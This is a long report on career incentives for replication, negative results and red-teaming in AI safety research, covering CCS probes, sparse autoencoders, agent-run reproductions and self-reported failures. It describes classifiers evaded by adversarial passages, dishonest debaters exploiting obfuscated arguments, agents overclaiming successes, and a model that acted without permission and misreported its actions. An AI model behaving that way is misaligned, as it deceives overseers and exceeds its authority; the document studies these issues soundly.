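Fabien Roger published an early reassessment as a blog post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He called the research direction promising but thought that readers had become too excited about it. Roger thanked two of the method's inventors for answering many of his questions, help that a stranger might not get. In 2023 another critic, Emmons, pointed out that principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, did 97–98% as well as CCS in the original experiments. CCS's new idea, the condition about probabilities,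 therefore seemed to add very little.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google then made the most thorough attempt, reported in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They had been keen to use CCS. With ordinary prompts they got high scores, in line with the original paper, so in the narrow sense their replication succeeded, but they disputed what the scores meant.

Their first argument needs no experiment. Take any yes-or-no property of a question and write h = 1 if the question has it and h = 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The formula gives

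(h − h)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

because either h or 1 − h is always zero. Zero is the best possible score, and the probe gets it whether h records what the model knows or something as irrelevant as the last word of the question.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this proves only that useless probes with perfect scores exist, not that training will find one, so they also ran experiments. They used three models, including one from the original paper, and trained each method from 50 random starting points. In one experiment, the task was to tell whether a film review was positive, and they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

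Real datasets are unlikely to contain such odd endings, so the team next added the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion of the review rather than whether the review was positive. When a prompt described her outlook only in general terms, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the texts to which that outlook applied. With a model trained to follow instructions, the team had to repeat Alice's opinion emphatically to get a similarly clear result.

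Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was supposed to reveal what a model knows even when its answers are dishonest. "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" showed that CCS probes could instead detect an irrelevant word added to the prompt, such as "banana", or the stated opinion of a character named Alice. The Alice result matters more for safety because the probe tracked what someone in the text believed instead of what the model knew. The human simulator in the eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) problem fails in much the same way, by giving the answer a human would believe.

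Farquhar and colleagues published their results as a preprint. All but one of them worked at Google DeepMind, and the three lead authors put their names in random order, which is easier for people with permanent jobs than for a doctoral student who needs to be first. They also cited earlier critics, crediting Roger with the idea of comparing CCS with a random probe and Emmons with the comparison with PCA. An informal post can therefore earn its author a citation if someone with more resources follows it up.

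Other researchers took up the criticism. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts that CCS depended on an unstated assumption about which feature stands out most in the activations. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a wider family of methods for getting reliable answers to questions that people can't check. No method performed reliably well on all three challenges. The two lead authors came from MATS and Anthropic's fellowship programme, both routes into the field for newer researchers. Roger, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author. His reassessment of CCS may have helped his career, but he has done much other work, so his case is weak evidence that such work leads to jobs.

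### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

The case against sparse autoencoders concerns a popular tool rather than a single result. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each number stands for a concept people can recognise, such as "living rooms". They can't check this directly, because nobody knows which concepts a model uses. Most had instead measured how accurately they could reconstruct the original activations from the list, which is easy to improve but is weak evidence that anyone understands the model better.

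Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, argued that a tool that helps people understand models should also beat simpler tools at some practical task. They knew of three studies in which sparse autoencoders had passed such a test, each about a single example, and only two in which the autoencoders had failed. With so few failures on record, an outsider couldn't tell whether sparse autoencoders nearly always worked or whether people seldom wrote up the failures.

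"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, it compares probes trained on a model's activations using five standard methods with probes trained on a sparse autoencoder's features.

Sparse autoencoders come in many sizes and settings, so anyone who tries them all and reports the best test score will probably find one that beats the baseline by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues prevented this by choosing the best method for each task on one set of data and scoring it on another. They compared the results with and without sparse autoencoders among the candidate methods. In ordinary conditions, the procedure chose a sparse autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered average performance.

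The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to help more under difficult conditions, but they found no overall improvement when they had few examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. Ordinary logistic regression often did better on data that differed from the training examples. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed good at spotting faults in the datasets, but the researchers got the same results with simple baselines after improving them.

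This negative result is fairly convincing, partly because one co-author, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had helped develop the kind of sparse autoencoder used in the main experiments. He had good reason to want it to succeed and was unlikely to have used it incorrectly. The team also repeated its main tests on a second model and published its code. Still, the tasks were all of one type, and Kantamneni and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may be useful for other types. Google DeepMind later reported disappointing results from its own work on sparse autoencoders.

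It is hard to say how much credit the work on CCS and sparse autoencoders brought its authors, because nobody has compared their careers with those of similar researchers who built new methods. The CCS work did give other researchers a set of sanity checks to reuse, and the sparse autoencoder work gave them a large collection of tasks.

### From class exercise to NeurIPS track

Researchers who replicate work without a laboratory's support have had one regular outlet since 2018, when Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR. Participants chose a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported their results. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a course at the University of Amsterdam built its whole curriculum around the challenge.

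A university course solves the incentive problem on a small scale. Students have to do a project anyway, and a teacher can mark the quality of the work whatever the result, so a failed replication can get as high a mark as a successful one. But course credit doesn't help a postdoc, and a student has only one term to do the work.

The organisers concede that machine learning's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward such work, and they have tried to make it more prestigious. They first published the studies in ReScience, a journal for reproductions in computational science. In 2023 they moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a better-known journal that reviews papers all year round. They held their first in-person conference at Princeton in 2025, and the challenge became an official track at NeurIPS in 2026.

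The new NeurIPS track for reproducibility papers is less of a change than it sounds, because its papers count as TMLR publications and do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. Under the *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, TMLR must have accepted a paper, with at most minor revisions, by 30 September 2026. A committee then checks that the paper suits the track and chooses between a talk and a poster. An author can truthfully write "presented at NeurIPS" on a CV, but an institution that counts conference papers might not count this one.

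Authors also have to go to Sydney, although NeurIPS is meeting in three cities in 2026. A separate track for journal papers accepted 88 papers, 64 of them from TMLR, for presentation across Sydney, Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). A replicator can't present the same paper in both tracks. Someone in Europe with a small travel budget might reasonably prefer the general journal track, even though it doesn't mark replication as valuable.

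The organisers were due to notify authors on 7 October 2026. They do not seem to have published a count of accepted papers by that date, so the number about safety isn't yet known. Numbers may well be small. In 2025, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams described the challenge as a small initiative with few submissions compared with the main conferences.

The track's scope may also exclude much safety research. Submissions must concern papers published at leading machine-learning conferences or journals since 2025. Safety researchers often publish on blogs or as company reports, and a failure to replicate one of those might not qualify. The track does accept failures, partial failures and confirmations, as well as studies that test whether a claim extends to new settings. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with Alice would fit that last description, but their target, CCS, is now too old. Schaeffer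 and colleagues' proposed track for refutations would be broader.

TMLR gives a "reproducibility certification" to some papers, including ones that, judging by their titles, aren't replications. The weekly digests of TMLR (2026) list one for a new framework for making models forget data, and TMLR gave others to a paper on planting backdoors in an image model and to a survey of robotics research. Rewarding authors whose own work is easy to reproduce is sensible too, but it makes the certification less useful as a credential for replicators, because an employer who sees it on a CV can't tell whether it was for a replication.

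### What happens when agents rerun the papers

If AI agents could repeat experiments cheaply, replication would depend less on anyone's career incentives. In September 2026, Salunkhe and colleagues tested whether agents could do this. They gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and, for each paper, chose in advance one result to reproduce and how close the agent had to come to it. A separate language model judged the attempts from the logs and saved outputs rather than the agents' own reports.

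| What the original researchers released | Best agent's success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

An agent's attempt cost $12.21 on average, including computing time, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66. Even a poorly paid student would cost far more for a week's work. But a human replicator can succeed much more often. Salunkhe and colleagues cite Raff's earlier effort, in which he reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code, though he chose many of the papers himself and didn't have to meet the same test. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the strongest agents available would probably have done better.

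At these success rates, an agent's failure is weak evidence against a paper. Suppose again that 80 of 100 claims are true and that nobody can reproduce the false ones. When everything is available, the best agent fails on 59 papers, and 20 of those (34%) make false claims. Without code, it fails on 85, of which 24% make false claims, barely above the 20% assumed before the test. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent followed the paper's method properly and still got a different number. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell how many of those mismatches were the agent's fault, because no human had repeated the experiments on the same computers.

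The agents' own reports aren't reliable evidence of success either. Together they claimed 128 successes, but the judge confirmed 73. The agent that overclaimed the most reported 43 successes, and the judge confirmed 10. The best agent underreported, claiming 19 when the judge confirmed 27.

Other tests have found lower costs or higher success rates on easier material. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes agents that check social-science papers for about $1.67 each with GPT-4o, an old model, but the agents start with a package of files for reproducing the results. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* reports that an agent matched all 158 of its targets in twelve runs on only four papers. The agent also divided the same paper into targets differently on repeated runs, so "all targets matched" can mean slightly different things each time.

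Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried the idea on a much larger scale. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, it invited people to use coding agents to try to reproduce papers from ICML 2026 and publish a logbook of each attempt. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of these papers, but only 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

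Some of these discoveries went beyond numbers that failed to reproduce. Participants found a flawed theorem about robustness, and a paper whose code trained a model towards a different goal from the one in its theory. Several authors confirmed the problems and began corrections. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some supposed falsifications turned out to be wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers re-verified every claimed falsification. Original authors who receive complaints also have to check them. Experiments became cheaper to run, but about 500 papers had a falsified or contested claim, so judging the results took more work.

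Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered small rewards: $20 of computing credit for each of the first 750 people who asked, another $4,000 of credit for the best reproductions, and a certificate for anyone with one verified logbook. The credit came to at most $19,000, or less than $3 per logbook. Participants also competed for places on a leaderboard, which gave them a reason to produce many logbooks quickly. In one logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena "tested" a paper about recommending suitable AI agents to users by having a model solve five maths problems. The logbook gives an estimated score of five points for this, one for each "toy-scale" check. Hugging Face said that its staff would read the logbooks before awarding prizes, which should have stopped such entries from winning but would not have kept them out of the record.

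In the model of the builder's choice, cheap agents raise b, the chance that somebody exposes a flawed method, so builders have more reason to test their own work. This effect is strongest for ordinary mistakes in code and arithmetic. An agent that reran the original CCS experiments would have reported a success, because the scores were right. Rerunning the experiments in an early paper on sparse autoencoders would not have revealed that a simpler method did as well. In both cases, someone had to doubt the interpretation and think of a new test. An agent may be able to do that too, but nobody has yet shown that agents do it reliably for safety research. The person who directs the agent may also struggle to get credit for the idea if all they have to show is one logbook among thousands.

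## Researchers who report that their own agenda failed

A replicator who can't reproduce a result has to work out whose mistake it is. The original researchers can judge this better, because they have the code and remember the experiments they didn't report. But they also have more to lose by reporting a failure, because they may have spent years raising money for the research, hiring people and persuading students to work on it.

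### Google DeepMind on sparse autoencoders

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for two of the company's open models. Training them took about 15% as much computation as training the larger of the two models, according to *Gemma Scope* (2024). The team hoped the autoencoders would help researchers protect against invented facts, deception and manipulation.

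Eight months later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, announced that they were giving this research lower priority. They had tried to use sparse autoencoders to detect users with harmful intentions, including users whose jailbreaks were not in the detector's training data. They expected that a detector relying on a few recognisable concepts would work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which can use all of the model's activations.

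The linear probe performed best, scoring about 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

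The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the original autoencoders were losing information that the task needed.

Smith and colleagues did report one success. An autoencoder feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless examples in their data contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. They fixed the data and noted that the flaw had probably helped the linear probe too.

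They published this as a forum post because they didn't think it would make a good paper. But two of them, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the larger comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, which ICML published in 2025. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that they "really wanted SAEs to win" but decided a rigorous negative result was still a contribution. A negative result could evidently earn a conference paper if it was broad enough.

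The forum post did well by LessWrong's standards. *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, a listing of the team's posts by Nanda, Conmy and colleagues, shows it with 117 points, compared with 73 and 80 for two earlier research updates. LessWrong also promoted the post, partly because it reported negative results.

Marks, another interpretability researcher, raised the serious objection that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a better detector, so the experiment was weak evidence about autoencoders in particular. He thought it tested whether detectors work better when they depend on only a few concepts. He was still grateful to the team for running it. One of the team's researchers replied that the experiment was only part of the reason for the change. Other practical tests had failed, the autoencoders had several known defects, and the few successes seemed contrived.

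The team was more critical of itself in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* admitted to "significant tactical errors" in the autoencoder work that had taken up much of 2024. The team had judged its progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. It now recommended starting with a practical task and trying the simplest methods first.

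In the same month the team released an even larger collection of autoencoders and related tools, for ten models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* tells forum readers that fundamental research on such tools remains a low priority, but that they may still be useful to others. Google DeepMind (2025) was more enthusiastic on the company's own website, comparing the collection to a microscope that lets researchers see what models are "thinking about". The two descriptions are compatible, but someone who read only the second would not learn that the team had doubts.

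The researchers risked some embarrassment and the value of a large investment, but little else, because their employer, a big company, had other uses for people who understand how models work internally.

### Redwood Research on adversarial training

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, had less to rely on if its research failed. One of its first projects was to make a language model continue stories without ever describing an injury, as a stand-in for an AI system that must never cause a catastrophe. Contractors looked for violent passages that a classifier would wrongly accept, and the researchers trained the classifier on them.

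In its first post about the results, Redwood presented the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive alignment. A commenter pointed out that adversarial training had only doubled the time that contractors with special rewriting tools needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26. One of the researchers agreed that they had been hoping for more.

In August 2022, Filan interviewed the project's leader, Daniel Ziegler, about what the team had learned (*Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, 2022). A month later, Ziegler published a much harsher assessment under his forum name, dmz (*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, 2022). He wrote that the team had fallen well short of its goal and regretted giving a misleading impression. The researchers also added a warning to the original post.

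New tests had made the results look worse. The classifier had learned little from about 6,000 adversarial examples. People had judged 79% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the training set to be injurious, but at an ordinary threshold the classifier accepted more than 99% of a separate set of such rewrites. A colleague took about 40 minutes to write an unmistakably gruesome passage that the classifier scored as 99.9% likely to be harmless. The training had also not reduced the failure rate on random samples, which was already only about 3 in 100,000.

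Ziegler didn't claim to have shown that adversarial training fails. The team used small models and updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tools. It also told the contractors to make the classifier as confident as possible that a passage was harmless, which encouraged them to submit borderline cases. Any of these choices could explain the poor result. As with a failed replication, an outsider can always ask whether a better team would have succeeded. To make the finding convincing, the team would have had to start almost from scratch.

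Redwood lost little recognition by being frank. The paper by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS 2022, and the self-critical post received 143 points on LessWrong. One reader later praised the researchers for admitting they had overstated their results, and thought they had not made a similar mistake since.

Redwood Research's funding also made the admission easier. When Redwood introduced itself to the effective altruism community, it had ten staff and a three-person board that included Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, so the funder was unlikely to first learn of the failure from a forum post. Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, later put its funding at about $20 million, a third of it for running a shared office.

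Thomas was answering outside critics who thought the project's failure should have surprised nobody, because researchers had been trying to make classifiers robust for almost a decade. Reporting your own failure can invite this criticism, because once the failure is confirmed, the only question left is whether you should have expected it. He accepted that earlier work on deliberately difficult examples was the right comparison, but said the one model he had tried from that work seemed much less robust than Redwood's.

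The critics also mentioned several rounds of layoffs as Redwood changed direction. Nothing suggests the honest post caused the layoffs. But when an organisation gives up an agenda, its leaders may earn respect for admitting the mistake while junior staff lose their jobs.

### Barnes and Christiano on debate

Christiano had made such an admission himself. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about a question while a human judge decides which gave the more true and useful information. They hoped an honest debater could expose a lie about a subject too complicated for the judge. In theory, a judge who can check only short arguments could settle questions whose full justification is astronomically long.

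That result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Beth Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people, mostly on physics questions, and kept changing the rules as dishonest debaters found ways to cheat. One rule let a debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent who didn't know how the debate had continued. But *Debate update* reported a trick that Barnes and Christiano could not stop. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a mistake neither side can find.

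Suppose a false argument divides each claim into two smaller ones, ten times over, and only one of the resulting 2^10 = 1,024 steps is wrong. The judge has time to follow a single path down to one step. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can lead the judge to it. One who knows only that the conclusion is false has to guess which half to challenge each time, and so finds the mistake with probability

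(1/2)^10 ≈ 0.1%

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because a dishonest debater can also claim that an honest argument hides a mistake. Barnes and Christiano called their earlier hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that, with realistic debaters, a judge can rely only on answers the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

They published this as a forum post and credited Geoffrey Irving and others with raising the general problem years before. Their own contribution was to show that people could often exploit it to win ordinary debates, and that the dishonest arguments were hard to tell from honest ones.

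The failure also gave other researchers an open problem, known as "obfuscated arguments", and later theorists have tried to design forms of debate that avoid it. Anyone who does so has reason to cite the researchers who described the problem, so describing it was better for those researchers' reputations than simply reporting that debate had not worked as hoped.

Neither author seems to have suffered professionally. Barnes was a researcher at OpenAI when Filan (2021) interviewed her about debate, and she later founded METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which ran the ELK contest. Both had salaries while they worked on debate, and Christiano was already well known.

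### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, made the bluntest admission of failure but gave the least evidence for it. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described a research programme, begun the year before, to find ways of building AI that people could understand better than today's neural networks. MIRI decided to keep most of the results private, partly because they might help people build dangerous systems sooner.

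Two years later, *2020 Updates and Strategy* (Bourgon, 2020) reported that the effort had "largely failed", meaning that Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it the main focus. MIRI continued some other research. Its January 2024 strategy update put more emphasis on persuading governments and the public to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI.

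MIRI's announcement was important to donors and job applicants. But the programme had no published method for other researchers to test and no experiments for them to examine, so they could learn only that a capable group had lost confidence in it. Secrecy also limited what MIRI could lose, because few outsiders use the work of a private programme.

### Self-reports and retractions in other sciences

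The Loss-of-Confidence Project invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their own published findings. It accepted only cases in which the author took responsibility for a theoretical or methodological problem that put the main result in doubt, so a failed replication alone wasn't enough.

The project published 13 such statements. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) also surveyed 316 researchers from various fields, and 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Most of them had not made this public. The respondents were volunteers and may have been unusually interested in the subject, so the true share could be lower. But even a much lower share would mean that readers never hear about many of these doubts.

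Fear for their reputation is one reason researchers might keep quiet about a failure, and studies of retractions give some idea of whether that fear is justified. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) tracked citations to an author's earlier papers after a journal retracted a later one. Each earlier paper lost an average of 6.9% of its citations per year compared with closely matched papers by other people. The loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves.

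*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found that when life scientists had a paper retracted, citations to their earlier work fell by about 10%. The drop was larger for eminent scientists than for others if the cause was misconduct, but eminence made no detectable difference after an honest mistake.

Junior researchers may still be right to worry. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2019) found that after a team's paper was retracted, eminent authors' earlier work lost few citations. Less eminent authors' earlier work lost substantially more, especially if they had an eminent co-author. Readers apparently assume that the famous person was not to blame. A doctoral student who wants to withdraw a paper written with a supervisor might therefore suffer most of the harm to reputation, and would need the supervisor's agreement.

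These results don't prove that admitting an error protects a researcher. People who report their own errors may have made more forgivable ones, or may already have been more trusted. Also, the studies measure citations to other papers, but a researcher who gives up an agenda may lose a grant or a job.

Even if self-reporting protects earlier work, it may not benefit the researcher overall. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers receive 100 citations a year, and there is a one in five chance that someone else will expose a flaw in a new one. By Lu and colleagues' figures, the expected loss from staying silent is 0.2 × 6.9 ≈ 1.4 citations a year. Meanwhile, the flawed paper continues to be cited and to count as a publication, so the researcher is usually better off saying nothing.

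### A workshop for second thoughts

Machine-learning researchers briefly had a place to publish doubts about their own work. ML Retrospectives, which began as a website and held a workshop at NeurIPS in 2019, invited people to write about their earlier papers, including flaws they had since noticed and results they had left out. The organisers wanted to make this a normal part of research. Taking part was less of a confession than retracting a paper, because an author might have changed their mind without having made an embarrassing mistake.

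The organisers held another workshop at ICML in 2020, and for NeurIPS later that year they widened the scope to include surveys and meta-analyses. The series seems to have ended there, and no large conference has made retrospectives a regular type of paper.

The workshops offered little career credit because a workshop paper counts for less than a conference paper in most hiring decisions. A retrospective can also lower the value of a conference paper that its author already has. An established researcher could write one as a public service, but a student would be using their time to weaken their own CV.

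### Failures that leave no record

In three of the four AI safety cases, the people who reported the failure had secure jobs or well-funded organisations, and in the fourth, MIRI's leaders were reporting on an organisation they ran. The known cases are therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a student who reported a failure. They also don't show that security makes people honest, since most people in secure positions have never published anything similar.

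The public record could mislead researchers about the risk of reporting a failed agenda. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 research agendas fail, 20 in well-funded groups and 80 among students and independent researchers. If half of the failures in well-funded groups are reported but only 5% of the rest, the public will see ten reports from well-funded groups and four from students and independents. If readers treat the ten kindly, candour will look safe. The researchers behind the other 76 student and independent failures may have kept quiet because they correctly expected worse treatment, and nobody will be able to count them.

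Writing up an abandoned project also takes time. Redwood's outside critics, who complained that it had left much of its other research unpublished, estimated that a write-up takes 10–20% of the time spent on a project. At that rate, a student whose ten-month project failed would need one or two months to write it up, which could instead go towards a project with a better chance of success. Rough notes would be quicker to post, but they might not contain enough detail to show why the project failed.

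Some findings are published where few people will notice them. In the discussion where Marks criticised the DeepMind experiment, another researcher described work from a 2023 training programme that compared simple ways of finding concepts inside a model. Linear probes classified well but mostly picked up accidental patterns. These results appeared in only one figure of a larger paper. In hindsight, the researcher thought a separate paper might have helped, since the field later spent a lot of effort rediscovering that simple baselines matter.

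### When a reversal costs little

Sceptics can argue that public reversals deserve less admiration than they get. An author who gives up an unpopular idea loses nothing by saying so, and may gain a reputation for honesty. By March 2025, several outside groups had already published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, so DeepMind's team was not alone in criticising them. The team also concluded that the field had probably over-invested in autoencoders, which spreads the blame for a choice the team had encouraged others to make.

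Researchers who report that their agenda failed can also use the report to promote their next one. In its December 2025 statement, DeepMind invited other researchers to join its new approach. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that judging interpretability by practical tasks favours methods that do well on those tasks, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. On this view, the team replaced one questionable measure of success with another and used the failure of the first to recommend the second.

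MIRI had a different advantage, because its leaders had long argued that making advanced AI safe is extremely difficult, and the failure of their own research programme fitted that argument. Redwood gave up a project but remained excited about adversarial training in general. This doesn't make the admissions insincere, and Redwood's researchers were plainly embarrassed by their first post. But deciding to report a failure is much harder for a researcher when it contradicts what they have publicly stood for.

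Readers can benefit from a reversal without knowing the author's motives, as long as it contains enough detail to check. Marks could dispute what the DeepMind experiment meant because Smith and colleagues had described their data, their baselines and even the correction that favoured the rival method, but nobody outside MIRI had enough detail to do the same for the research it abandoned.

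## Hiring, pay and standing of red-teamers in AI laboratories

AI companies employ people to break their own safeguards and pay them whether or not they succeed. In return, the companies decide what their testers may publish and whether to act on their findings, and can dismiss them.

Research scientists at AI laboratories invent attacks and publish some of them. Safeguards teams and frontier red teams test their laboratory's products and newest models. Contractors and crowd workers also look for failures, but earn an hourly rate or a fee per task.

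### Salaries for breakers and builders

The research jobs at OpenAI come closest to what academics who break safety methods do. OpenAI advertised *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) at $295,000 to $445,000 a year plus equity. On its careers page, the company promises that this researcher's findings will directly influence product launches, and says the team's tasks include publishing work on why safety measures break. The salary range is the same for *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming*, a job building programs that search for a model's failures.

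Frontier red teams differ from university research groups. Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* describes a small team in the company's policy organisation that studies the newest models' hacking abilities, builds defences, and prepares demonstrations for policymakers. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) is a job attacking the company's products as a fraudster or hacker would. OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* is a similar job on a team that detects abuse, and includes some work on reports submitted to the company's safety bounty.

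Few job adverts are for people who only build safety methods, so a comparison has to include people who train models. The Anthropic examples below come from the job-board listing *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* (Serendipath, 2026) and Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026). Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training a model, and post-training then shapes its behaviour, including its safety. The OpenAI examples are the company's *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026) and *Researcher, Context* (2026), and an agent safety job advertised on its own site.

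| Employer and job | Mainly | Advertised salary | Date in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team (Cyber) | Breaking | $320,000–850,000 | Online in March |
| Anthropic, Red Team Engineer, Safeguards | Breaking | $320,000–405,000 | Posted in July |
| Anthropic, Pre-training | Building | $350,000–850,000 | Posted in April |
| Anthropic, Post-Training | Building | $350,000–500,000 | Posted in March |
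| OpenAI, Misalignment Research | Breaking | $295,000–445,000 | Posted in April |
| OpenAI, Automated Red Teaming | Breaking | $295,000–445,000 | Online in May |
| OpenAI, Red Team Specialist (Cyber) | Breaking | $198,000–320,000 | Online in August |
| OpenAI, Agent Post-Training | Building | $295,000–445,000 | Posted in April |
| OpenAI, Context (Agent Post-Training) | Building | $250,000–380,000 | Posted in May |
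| OpenAI, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations | Both | $380,000–500,000 | Online in September |

OpenAI offers its red-teaming researchers the same salary range as the people who train its agents. Its red-teaming specialist has a lower range, with a midpoint of $259,000, which is 30% below the $370,000 midpoint for both red-teaming research jobs. At Anthropic, the safeguards engineer's midpoint is about 15% below the post-training engineer's, while the frontier red team's range has the same maximum as the pre-training range. OpenAI's agent safety job pays more than any of its red-teaming jobs, but it combines building with testing, so the higher pay doesn't show that OpenAI values builders more.

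These are only ten adverts, and a range as wide as $320,000 to $850,000 makes it hard to predict what a new employee will be paid. Equity could also change the comparison, because OpenAI doesn't state how much it offers with each job. There seem to be no public figures on how many red-teamers either company hires, how long they stay or how often they are promoted. Anthropic tells senior applicants to its frontier red team that they will set research strategy, so that team at least has a senior role to aim for. The adverts for the safeguards engineer and the OpenAI specialist mention nothing comparable.

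Anthropic requires applicants for the safeguards job to have a public body of work, such as CVE numbers, blog posts or disclosed bounty reports. Someone whose best work was for Anthropic's own private bounty programme may not qualify, because its terms require confidentiality.

### Contractors and difficult material

Contractors and crowd workers have much less security than staff. Participants in Gray Swan's 2025 contest with UK AISI averaged about $5.70 an hour, assuming each attempt took a minute. Anthropic's lowest advertised red-team salary is $160 an hour for a 2,000-hour year, 28 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap because many contestants were beginners or played for fun, though the best did much the same work as salaried staff. Ordinary contractors' rates presumably fall in between.

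Some testers also have to work with disturbing material. Redwood's contractors spent their time looking for violent passages that a classifier would miss. OpenAI wants applicants for a job testing biological safeguards to be resilient when they handle sensitive material, so it evidently expects the work to strain some people. It would take interviews or surveys to learn how many testers find the work distressing and what help they get, and findings about permanent staff might not apply to contractors, who can lose income by refusing a task.

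### Carlini's move to Anthropic

For research scientists, the right to publish can matter more than salary. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years largely because it had become considerably harder to get papers approved. He had managed to publish only by forcing papers through "regardless of what the rules say". He argued that research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientific papers should be free of publicity and legal hedging. He blamed DeepMind's leadership, not his colleagues or immediate managers.

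Carlini kept the details of his complaints private, so outsiders can't judge how reasonable DeepMind's objections were. That month, DeepMind's interpretability team released its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, so the company did allow some negative findings to be published. But a research tool that performs badly is less awkward for a business than a security flaw in its products.

He also considered starting a security non-profit, which several funders were interested in supporting, and briefly thought about applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of large models before their release. He also thought that he was better at technical work than at advising other people, and that a job at a company would be easier to leave if it went badly. Before deciding, he spent well over twenty hours talking to Anthropic staff, from the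 co-founders to junior researchers. He concluded that they regarded safety as something to publish and not as a competitive advantage, but he advised never trusting a company completely.

Carlini admitted that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. Someone with three attractive job options can make publication a condition of accepting one, but a new graduate rarely can. Carlini's account may understate the problem at DeepMind. If a well-known researcher had to push that hard to get papers approved, less established colleagues may have given up on theirs, and nobody outside would know which papers were never published.

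Carlini clearly has high standing inside Anthropic. In a 2026 post, Willison mentions a report that Carlini, accompanied by the heads of Anthropic's frontier red team and safeguards organisation, was about to meet US Commerce Department officials during a dispute over access to the company's models. Few testers will have such access to government, or three organisations to choose from.

### Whether a finding can stop a release

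In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* relays a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had flagged problems during testing. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the safety team found that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and used outside tools unsafely, and that it failed to tell users accurately what it had done.

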